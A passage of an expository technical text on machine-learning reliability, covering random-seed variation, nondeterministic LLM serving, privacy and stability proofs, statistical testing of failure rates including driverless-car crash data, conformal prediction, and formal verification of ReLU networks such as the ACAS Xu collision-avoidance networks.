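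Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem underspecification in 2020. A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. In one of their examples, the number of people infected in the first weeks of an epidemic grows at a rate that depends only on the infection rate minus the recovery rate. Infection and recovery rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per day therefore fit the early data as well as rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and more early data would not distinguish them. In the standard epidemic model, 94% of the population is eventually infected with the first pair of rates and 68% with the second. The team found similar problems in deep networks, including eye disease classifiers that performed similarly on ordinary test images but differently on photographs from a type of camera absent from training.

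Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because the system's actions determine which data it sees next. Peter Henderson and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 by training a simulated robot to run. They repeated the training ten times with identical settings but different seeds, then averaged the results in two groups of five. The two average learning curves were so far apart that a reader could have attributed them to different algorithms.

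Language models trained from scratch seem to vary less with the random seed, at least in average scores. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training mostly followed the same course, but a few runs were outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far models from different seeds disagree in the probabilities they give to the next token. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply. Larger ones slowly converged again, but the smallest never did. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, which matters when a model must be reliable about rare words such as drug names.

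An average result can also be stable across random seeds when the result for a particular skill is not. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a three-billion-parameter model trained with three different seeds averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 on a set of tasks. Training on an artificial language first raised this average by 1.7 to 1.9 points for every seed. On a grammar test, it changed the score by −0.3 to +0.9 depending on the seed, so a team that used only one seed could have reported either a gain or a loss.

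Results vary most when models are fine-tuned on small datasets. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that accuracy on one inference task had a variance of 18.22 across five seeds, a standard deviation of more than four points. It found that no seed, including the popular 42, was best everywhere.

### Variation that does little harm

Jordan argues that much of the variation in test scores between training runs does not reflect differences in the quality of the models. He trained the same CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times. The best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst, and some runs made 10% fewer errors than the average. To find out whether the high-scoring runs had produced better models, he split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. He estimates that accuracy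 over all images from the same distribution has a standard deviation across runs of 0.033 points, compared with 0.15 on the test set.

He also shows why the test-set variation is unavoidable. It follows from a property called calibration, which trained networks approximately have. Consider all the papayas that 70% of runs label "tasty". Calibration means that 70% of them really are tasty. A run mislabels a tasty one with probability 0.3 and a bad one with probability 0.7, so the average error on this group is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The variance of each right-or-wrong outcome is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is half the error. The ratio is the same for any other percentage. If the runs' errors on different inputs are independent, the variance of the test error over n inputs is therefore

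error / (2n)

For an error of 5% on 10,000 inputs, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. It fitted Jordan's results on 511 two-label tasks almost perfectly. A developer can use it to judge from a single run whether an improvement of 0.2 points is likely to be luck.

This is good news for anyone who only cares about the average error, but it doesn't help a person who depends on the result for one particular input. Of the 60,000 networks, 36% classified one test image correctly and 61% classified another correctly, so whether a network got either image right depended on the seed. Jordan's result is compatible with the disagreements over medical scans that Lockfisch and colleagues found, since networks can make the same number of errors but on different patients.

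Jordan reports two exceptions, unstable training and distribution shift. Training was unstable when he fine-tuned the larger version of BERT, whose true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, ten times that of the smaller version. For image classifiers trained on photographs, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on new photographs and 0.257 on sketches. McCoy's sentence pairs fit this pattern of distribution shift. Seeds matter most on data that differs from the training data, and developers are least likely to have a test for such data.

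### Different answers at temperature zero

A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, when it draws no random numbers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab (2025) ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

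When a language model is answering rather than being trained, the same request can get different answers because servers process several users' requests together, and this batch changes with traffic. Engineers had usually blamed cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is rarely the cause, since the server returns exactly the same bits when given exactly the same batch. When many requests arrive, each core can do all the additions for one request, but when few arrive, the software splits one request's sum among several cores to keep them busy. In the example above, a single core adding from left to right gets 0.6000000000000001, while two cores, one of which handles 0.2 + 0.3, get 0.6. If two tokens are almost tied for first place, a difference like this can swap them, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different text.

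*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of GPUs also affect a model's output. The effect is largest in models that reason at length, because an early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

The remedy is to make the computation batch-invariant, meaning the additions for each request happen in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

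SGLang adopted the method within weeks, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. vLLM, another popular serving program, also offers it, though its *Batch Invariance* page still labels it a beta feature. DeepSeek built it into both the training and the use of its V4 models.

Most public services don't use batch-invariant serving because it is slow. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one user's request for a repeatable answer cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. Recent designs slow serving less. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast routines and controls the shape of the batches instead, which raised throughput by 15–324% over batch-invariant serving. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only those choices of routine that depend on the batch. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token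 as standard serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in repeatable modes. In the same study, a change in load alone altered the standard server's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

Switching on a server's repeatable mode does not guarantee repeatable outputs. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the raw outputs of vLLM and SGLang in these modes stayed identical, bit for bit, when they varied the batch, how the server split the prompt, and the reuse of stored results. With Llama 3.1, three of the four configurations passed every test. With Gemma 3, all four failed in every category. vLLM's list of validated models includes Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, so buyers have reason to check it. Qin and colleagues also built a server and proved it repeatable under stated assumptions about the compiler and other components. Its outputs matched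 in all 5,488 comparisons. They note that a server can meet their definition of repeatability and still compute the wrong result every time.

Rounding can also spoil training. In reinforcement learning for language models, one program usually generates the answers and another computes the updates, and the two round differently. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, the reward collapsed partway through training unless the lab corrected for the mismatch or made the two programs agree bit for bit. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an open-source implementation that makes the two programs match exactly.

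### Repeatable but not predictable

With a fixed seed and the precautions above, anyone who has the same data, software and hardware can produce the same model again. The run is repeatable but not predictable, because the only known way to learn what model a seed produces is to train with it. The model trained with seed 7 is a poor guide to what seed 8 would produce. It is also a poor guide to what seed 7 would produce after somebody corrects one label in the data, since that correction disturbs training far more than a one-bit change does.

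A method can also be predictable without being repeatable. Suppose a developer trains a logistic regression with a ridge penalty on shuffled data, using shrinking step sizes and no fixed seed. Each run takes a different path and its results differ in the last digits, but the developer knows from a theorem that all runs converge to the same solution.

For a deep network, the predictable quantities are the average accuracy across training runs, its spread, and how often two runs give different predictions. Fixing the seed hides these quantities. A tester who runs the same training recipe five times with seed 42 will get the same score each time and may mistake this for stability.

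### Proofs that use randomness

Randomness can also support guarantees. In 2016, Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer proved that stochastic gradient descent cannot depend much on any single example if training is short enough. They compared training runs that use the same random choices on two sets of n examples differing in one example. If the loss is convex and smooth, its slope never exceeds G, and the step size η is small enough, short runs produce similar models on average.

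1. Each step picks one example at random, so it picks the one that differs with probability 1/n.
2. If it picks any other example, the two sets of weights move no further apart.
3. If it picks the one that differs, they move apart by at most 2ηG.
4. After T steps, the expected distance is at most 2ηGT/n, so the expected loss on any input differs by at most 2ηG²T/n.

This also limits the average generalisation gap. If swapping a training example for a fresh one barely changes the model, its loss on its training examples cannot be much lower than its loss on new ones. With G = 1, a step size of 0.01 and one pass through the data, the average gap is at most 0.02.

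Without convexity, point 2 fails and gaps can grow, as the one-bit experiment showed. Hardt and colleagues still obtain a bound for steps that shrink in proportion to 1/t. It relies on examples being chosen at random, so that the one that differs will probably not turn up until late, when the steps are small and the gap has little time left to grow. For deep networks trained over many passes, this bound is usually too loose to use. It also holds on average over seeds and training sets, so it gives no guarantee for one frozen model.

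Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, makes randomness part of the definition. A training algorithm A has this property with parameter ε if

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S)

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible models. With ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.105. If 1% of runs without a patient's record would give a model that harms the patient, then at most 1.105% of runs with the record will. An algorithm without randomness can satisfy this only by ignoring the data.

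For deep networks, the usual method limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every step. It satisfies a slightly weaker definition, which allows a small probability of failure, and it normally reduces accuracy. The proof does not need a convex loss, which is rare among guarantees for deep learning. The definition above also limits the average gap between training error and true error to e^ε − 1. For ε = 0.1 this limit is about 10.5 percentage points, but for ε = 1 it is about 172, which rules nothing out because the gap cannot exceed 100.

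The noise must stay secret, because anyone who knows the seed can subtract it. A developer who promises privacy therefore cannot include the seed in a public record of the run. Adding noise to the inputs, a method called randomised smoothing, can also support proofs about single predictions.

### A procedure for developers and certifiers

The number of runs to train depends on how rare a fault you want to catch. If a share p of runs has a fault, the probability that none of k runs has it is (1 − p)ᵏ. After five good runs, the share of bad ones could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. After ten it could be 26%, and it takes 59 good runs to get it down to 5%. Research papers often use five runs, which is enough to reveal gross instability but little else. A developer who can do only one large pretraining run can still repeat the fine-tuning with many seeds and the pretraining at a smaller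 size, but should not make claims about what another large run would produce.

All the seeds should change together, since any one source causes nearly the full variation. The developer then compares more than the average score:

- the worst run as well as the mean
- accuracy for each group of users and on each special test, where McCoy's models came apart
- the spread of test scores against Jordan's formula, because a much larger spread points to real differences in quality
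- the inputs on which the runs disagree, as candidates for human review

When networks are calibrated, two training runs disagree on about as many inputs as either gets wrong. Summers and Dinneen's networks fit this pattern, with 10.7% disagreement and 10% error. But low disagreement does not prove accuracy. Pairs of McCoy and colleagues' models disagreed on only 6.9% of the standard test, although each model got about 16% of it wrong, and all 100 models had 526 mistakes in common.

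If the developer picks the best run, the data used for picking cannot also serve as the final test, because luck would inflate the score. Averaging the predictions of several networks is often a better use of the extra runs. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, averages of ten networks disagreed with each other on 2.9% of images, but each average took ten times as much computation to train as a single network.

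The record of the chosen model should let someone else rebuild the model and check that the deployed copy is the same. It should include the version of the data, the code, the seeds (or a sealed copy, if privacy depends on them), and a checksum of the final weights, which is a short number that changes if any weight does. For the model in use, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) obtained identical bits after fixing the type of GPU, the software versions, the number format of the weights and its matching routines, and how the GPUs shared the work. The developer should record these settings, along with the batch settings and the outputs for a set of reference inputs.

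A certifier should accept one frozen model together with the software that serves it, rather than the training recipe, because McCoy's 100 models show that a good score for one training run can reveal little about the next. Certifying the weights alone is not enough, because the same weights gave different answers under different loads. If the server is not batch-invariant, the developer can either make it so or test under the range of loads expected in use. The small changes caused by load may leave an average error rate about the same, but they invalidate a claim about a particular answer.

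After an update to the server or its hardware, the developer reruns the reference inputs. If the outputs differ from the earlier ones, the old test results no longer describe the system exactly, and the developer must repeat the tests. A match on a few hundred inputs is encouraging, but the updated system may still round differently on others.

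## Estimating failure rates by testing

Once a developer has frozen a model and the software that serves it, they can estimate how often it is wrong by running it on new cases with known answers. Hoeffding's inequality, which earlier gave the number of examples needed to check a single rule fixed in advance, applies here too. With 10,000 i.i.d. test cases and 95% confidence, the margin of error is √(ln(2/0.05)/20,000) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. This margin does not depend on the number of parameters, because the test cases played no part in choosing the model. The same margin applies to the million-parameter network whose training data gave a useless bound of 14.9 on the gap.

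The margin is often smaller still, because Hoeffding's inequality must also hold for error rates near 50%, where test results vary most by chance. ResNet18 got 5.8% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images wrong. The usual approximation, which takes this lower error rate into account, gives a margin of about half a percentage point.

### Using the same test set twice

The 1.4-point margin applies to a model that the developer fixed before seeing any test result. If the developer fixes 1,000 models in advance, tests them all and keeps the best, the union bound raises the margin to 2.3 points. The estimate can be off by much more when each new model depends on earlier test scores.

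Suppose a test has 10,000 cases with two equally common labels, and a developer can see a model's score but not the labels. The developer submits a model that answers at random, though always the same way for the same input. Its score will typically be within about half a percentage point of 50%. If the score is below 50%, the developer reverses all the answers. After 1,000 such submissions, the models score 50.4% on average, and the developer combines them by majority vote. The small advantages add up, so the combined model gets about 60% of the test cases right, but it is still no better than chance on new cases.

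Developers do something milder whenever they adjust a model, look at the test score and adjust it again. They can correct for this by keeping a final test set that nobody has used for any decision. A certifier could also hold the test set and report only "pass" or "fail". If a developer then gets ten attempts, they learn so little from each failure that the union bound for ten models still applies, and the margin is 1.7 points.

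### The rule of three

Testers hope to see no serious failures during the test. As with faulty training runs, the chance that n independent cases bring no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is −3.00 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So if n cases produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 200 papayas without a mistake, this limit is 1.5%. The limit rises to 4.7/n if there is one failure and 6.3/n if there are two.

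Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that this kind of confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of a test without failures would have been at most 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the system is below the limit, because that probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

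For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of cases. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which is 34 years for one machine or four months for a hundred. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the limit civil aviation uses for catastrophic failures, takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one machine. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

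### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a tester would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure when running one copy, and 114 years when running 10,000 copies. The calculation treats software as a black box, so it applies to neural networks as well as hand-written programs.

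Engineers had hoped to avoid such waits by extrapolating. Failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, and one can fit a curve to the trend. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. At ten inputs a second, the flight system would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. On the fitted curve, programmers would reach that level after removing 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

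Redundancy has a different problem, which is that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose three teams write versions of a program and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together about three times in a trillion executions. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would allow. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Networks trained with different seeds can share mistakes too, as McCoy's language models did.

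Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayes' theorem, which updates a prior probability with new data. If an observer has no prior opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours to have 50% confidence in a billion more. The developer's track record gives only limited additional assurance. If the same method succeeded in all ten earlier projects, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it fails in the next one is still 1 in 12.

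In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say they never proposed a fixed limit on the failure rate that anyone can show, although many readers took their earlier paper to set one at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. In their view, the limit depends on the system and on how much testing the developer can do. The protection system of the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B, for example, had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. To show this, the rule of three requires 30 million simulated demands without a failure. If each took a tenth of a second, the test would last 35 days. They argue that the main doubts about a test of that size concern the simulator and the program that decides which answers count as correct.

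### Adding evidence from before the test

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. For example, engineers may have proved that a simple emergency brake works, or simulated the system for years. Bayes' theorem can combine such evidence with test results, but it needs a complete prior distribution over failure rates, and nobody can justify one in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements that the assessor can defend. It then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among those consistent with these statements.

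Zhao and colleagues apply it to deaths caused by driverless cars. In 2013, the American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose that, before any road tests, an assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than that. How many miles without a death would make the assessor 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers?

1. Confidence of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and 95% to odds of 19 to 1.
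2. In the least favourable case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, with a rate of ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. A car that misses the goal is only just worse than human drivers, with a rate of p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, because such a car is the hardest to catch.
3. After n miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of about e^((p − ε)n).
4. The assessor therefore needs n = ln(19/9)/(p − ε), which is about 69 million miles.

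The rule of three, which uses no prior evidence, requires 275 million miles. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million. No amount of driving would justify claiming a failure rate below the original goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

The saving depends entirely on the initial 90% confidence, which other evidence must justify. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) warns that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are "so often wrong". Even with this method, testing cannot practically establish aviation's figure, because raising confidence from 90% to 95% that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 750 million failure-free hours, or 85,000 years.

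### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, made the figure of 275 million miles famous. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance, even in the easiest case, in which no one dies. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would mean driving until about 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance that the test succeeds, would take 11 billion miles. They concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

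By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
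| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The injury figure is based on about 180 Waymo crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate. With counts this large, chance could shift the 82% by only about three points in either direction, and the choice of comparison group matters more.

Waymo's comparison group is all passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same counties, excluding freeways and weighted towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The group includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the 82% is an improvement on today's traffic, not on a sober, attentive driver in a new car. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the improvement. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its injury claims were 92% lower than for all cars and 90% lower than for recent models. Waymo has no comparable crash rate for sober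 drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

The human figure also includes a correction for crashes not reported to the police, an estimated 32% of those with injuries. Without it, the reduction would be about three-quarters. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day. The reduction also varied widely by city and type of crash. It was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, and 96% for collisions at intersections but 48% for rear-end collisions.

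An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, supports this finding. It found 81% fewer injury crashes in four cities, according to the trade group NetChoice. Such studies still depend partly on Waymo, because companies must report crashes but not how many miles they drive (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). Together, the studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than the traffic around them, on the kinds of road they have used. Analysts caution that those are only city roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

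The evidence about deaths is much weaker, and Waymo considers its mileage too small for a comparison. At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would lead to about three deaths. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5.2% chance of causing none, so even a perfect record would fall just short of 95% confidence. The last row of the table includes deaths, but it contains only about three Waymo crashes. Waymo also reconstructed past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but it depends on the simulation being realistic.

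The 271.3 million miles also combine every software release so far, so the 82% is an average over many versions and does not directly describe the next one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more driving an update requires. Suppose the old version has completed the 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles, while one who is only 80% sure needs 170 million. The second figure is more than the old version needed because the strong prior belief was about the old version.

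The wait is far shorter for injuries. If a new release had Waymo's average rate, it would have one or two injury crashes in its first two million miles, while human drivers would have seven or eight. If it had two or fewer, Waymo could say with 95% confidence that the release has a lower rate than human drivers. Waymo's fleet drives two million miles in about a week or less, but the release has to be on the road already.

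### Conformal prediction

A developer can also use test cases to attach a range to each prediction. Conformal prediction does this for any model, and the range contains the true value with a probability the developer chooses. Suppose the papaya buyer has a frozen model that predicts sugar content and wants ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time.

1. Measure the sugar content of 999 new papayas. These are the calibration cases.
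2. Give each one a score, the distance between the model's prediction and the measured value.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 1.8.
4. For every new papaya, report the model's prediction plus or minus 1.8.

The new papaya also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If all 1,000 papayas are i.i.d. and no scores are tied, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 1,000. Its score is below 1.8 exactly when its rank is 900 or lower, and the chance of that is 900/1,000. The proof requires no assumptions about the model. If the predictions are bad, the scores are large and the ranges are wide, but the ranges still contain the true value 90% of the time.

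The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new papayas. A buyer who calibrates once could get lower coverage, but for 95% of calibration sets of this size, the ranges cover between 88% and 92% of new papayas.

Coverage can be much worse for particular kinds of fruit. If a tenth of the papayas belong to a variety the model always misjudges badly, the ranges could miss every one of them and contain the true sugar content for all the others. Barber and colleagues raise this concern about subgroups of patients. Other researchers proved the limit on input-by-input guarantees mentioned in the first section. If inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees 90% coverage at every input, for every distribution, must produce ranges of infinite average length. The reason is similar to that behind the no-free-lunch theorem. None of the 999 papayas has exactly the same firmness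 as the new one, so fruit of that exact firmness might have any sugar content. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites related results showing that some weaker goals cannot be achieved either.

If sugar content changes smoothly with firmness, some methods achieve coverage that approaches 90% at each input as the data grow. Without that assumption, the buyer can calibrate each variety separately, which gives 90% coverage for each but requires a new set of measurements for each variety. Very high coverage requires many measurements, just as demonstrating a very low failure rate requires many tests. To miss only one case in 100,000, the buyer needs at least 99,999 calibration cases, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of scores.

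### How a test can mislead

All these calculations assume the test cases are new to the model, and leaked data breaks that assumption. If a hospital divides its scans at random, scans of the same patient can end up in both the training set and the test set, and the model may recognise the patient instead of the disease. If a quarter of the test cases are near-copies of training cases and the model gets all of those right, a true error rate of 8% will appear as 6%.

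An unrepresentative sample can cause a larger error. Suppose a vision system misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. If 5% of the test pictures show night scenes, its measured miss rate is about 1.5%. In a fleet that meets 40% of its pedestrians at night, the rate is 4.6%. Adding more test pictures in the same proportions makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

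A test gives less information when its cases depend on one another. Suppose a developer takes 10,000 video frames from 100 drives. If the model gets either every frame right or every frame wrong within each drive, the test gives only as much information as 100 independent cases, and the margin is 14 percentage points instead of 1.4. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative Bayesian method to dependent cases. The assessor states how confident they are that each result depends on the one before.

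The records may also omit details needed to assess safety. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can override a car's planned move. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. They found that a log recording only four failures, without separating the two kinds, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. Deciding what counts as a failure is also difficult. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, analysts have to work out what would have happened without braking to judge whether it was necessary.

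Finally, a developer may change the model after the test, often to fix a failure that the test revealed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence to come from the software version that the claim covers, and requires some road testing of each new version. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can raise the failure rate by any amount, and that only a long run without failures gives much assurance that a fix has not raised it.

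## Proving what a trained network does over a range of inputs

Verification covers every input in a set, while testing covers only the inputs someone tried. The developer must first define the set with constraints, such as a range for each input variable, and define the acceptable outputs the same way. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that every input in the set gives an acceptable output. It may instead find a counterexample, an input in the set whose output is unacceptable, or run out of time.

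### A network small enough to check by hand

Most verifiers target networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Here is a network with two of them:

y = a − b, where a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Let x₁ lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose the specification requires y to be at least 0.5. The simplest way to check this is interval bound propagation, which works out a range for each quantity in turn:

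1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.7 and 1.3. Both are positive, so a has the same range.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so b lies between 0 and 0.3.
3. Therefore y is at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property. It doesn't disprove the property either, because no input gives y = 0.4. That output would require both a at its minimum, which needs x₁ = 0.3, and b at its maximum, which needs x₁ = 0.7. The intervals don't record that a and b depend on the same x₁.

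Branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Here the natural split is on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ ≤ x₂, then b = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.7.
- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.8.

So y is at least 0.7 for every input in the set, and the property holds. The bound cannot be improved, since x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.4 give exactly 0.7. If the specification had required y ≥ 0.75, that input would be a counterexample.

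Tighter bounds can make splitting unnecessary. For z between −0.3 and 0.3, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 0.3)/2. Replacing b with this line gives y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.15, which is at least 0.6. Because this bound keeps x₁ as a variable, it proves y ≥ 0.5 without splitting. The strongest verifiers compute linear bounds like this on graphics processors and split only where the bounds are too loose. They can also split the range of an input. Here, splitting the range of x₁ at 0.5 and using plain intervals on each half also gives a lower bound of 0.6.

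### Why no known verifier is fast on every network

Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. If a method could always do this in polynomial time, every problem whose solutions are easy to check could also be solved in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

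A verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT problem, because any 3-SAT problem can be turned into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For that clause, ReLU(r − p − q) is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The expression p − ReLU(2p − 1) is zero if p is exactly 0 or 1, and positive in between. The network adds up these terms for all clauses and variables, and the verifier has to prove that the sum is always above zero. Any counterexample is a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

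Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* recounts how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis said that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. The NP-completeness result still stands, because it depends only on translations like the one above. P versus NP also remains open, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still slower than any polynomial. But the refutation removes one argument that verification must take exponential time in the worst case.

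Practical verifiers do better than the worst case on many networks. Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. It treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables and at first lets them violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs violations one at a time, splitting a ReLU into two cases only when necessary. Many ReLUs never had to be split, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more. Earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, for example with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

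### ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues verified networks from a prototype for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. The system's table of precomputed instructions takes up more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. The prototype replaces this table with 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous instruction and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same height.

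Every network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading, and the two speeds. It has 300 ReLUs in six layers and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The network's advice is the option with the lowest score.

A property for these networks specifies a range for each input, which together define a set of encounters, and a rule the scores must satisfy throughout that set. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the output is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and is never "clear of conflict" if it is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs do not change the instruction.

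Ten of their properties have since become a standard benchmark, with four checked on all 45 networks and six on one network each. That makes 186 problems. The property holds in 139 of them and has a counterexample in the other 47. When the benchmark was new, some problems took days and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers each solved all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Each counterexample is a specific encounter in which the prototype breaks a rule, so an engineer can look up what the old table would have done.

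This task suits proof unusually well. The inputs are physical quantities with known limits, so a box can cover a large share of the encounters a drone might meet, and an engineer can state the rule in terms of the same quantities. There are also only five inputs, so cutting each range into ten parts gives 100,000 smaller boxes. A tiny colour picture has 3,072 numbers, and cutting the range of each in two would give more than 10⁹²⁴ boxes. Galibert and colleagues found that proofs over the whole input space are feasible only in specific cases with few dimensions.

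Even this proof covers only the instruction given at one moment, and whether two aircraft miss each other also depends on how the drone moves after each instruction. Reachability analysis accounts for this movement by calculating, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could reach. The result depends on how accurate the model of the motion is. One recent benchmark has 80 problems about whether a controller keeps a small quadrotor stable, and two verifiers solved them all. The benchmark models the quadrotor with a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations of motion, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

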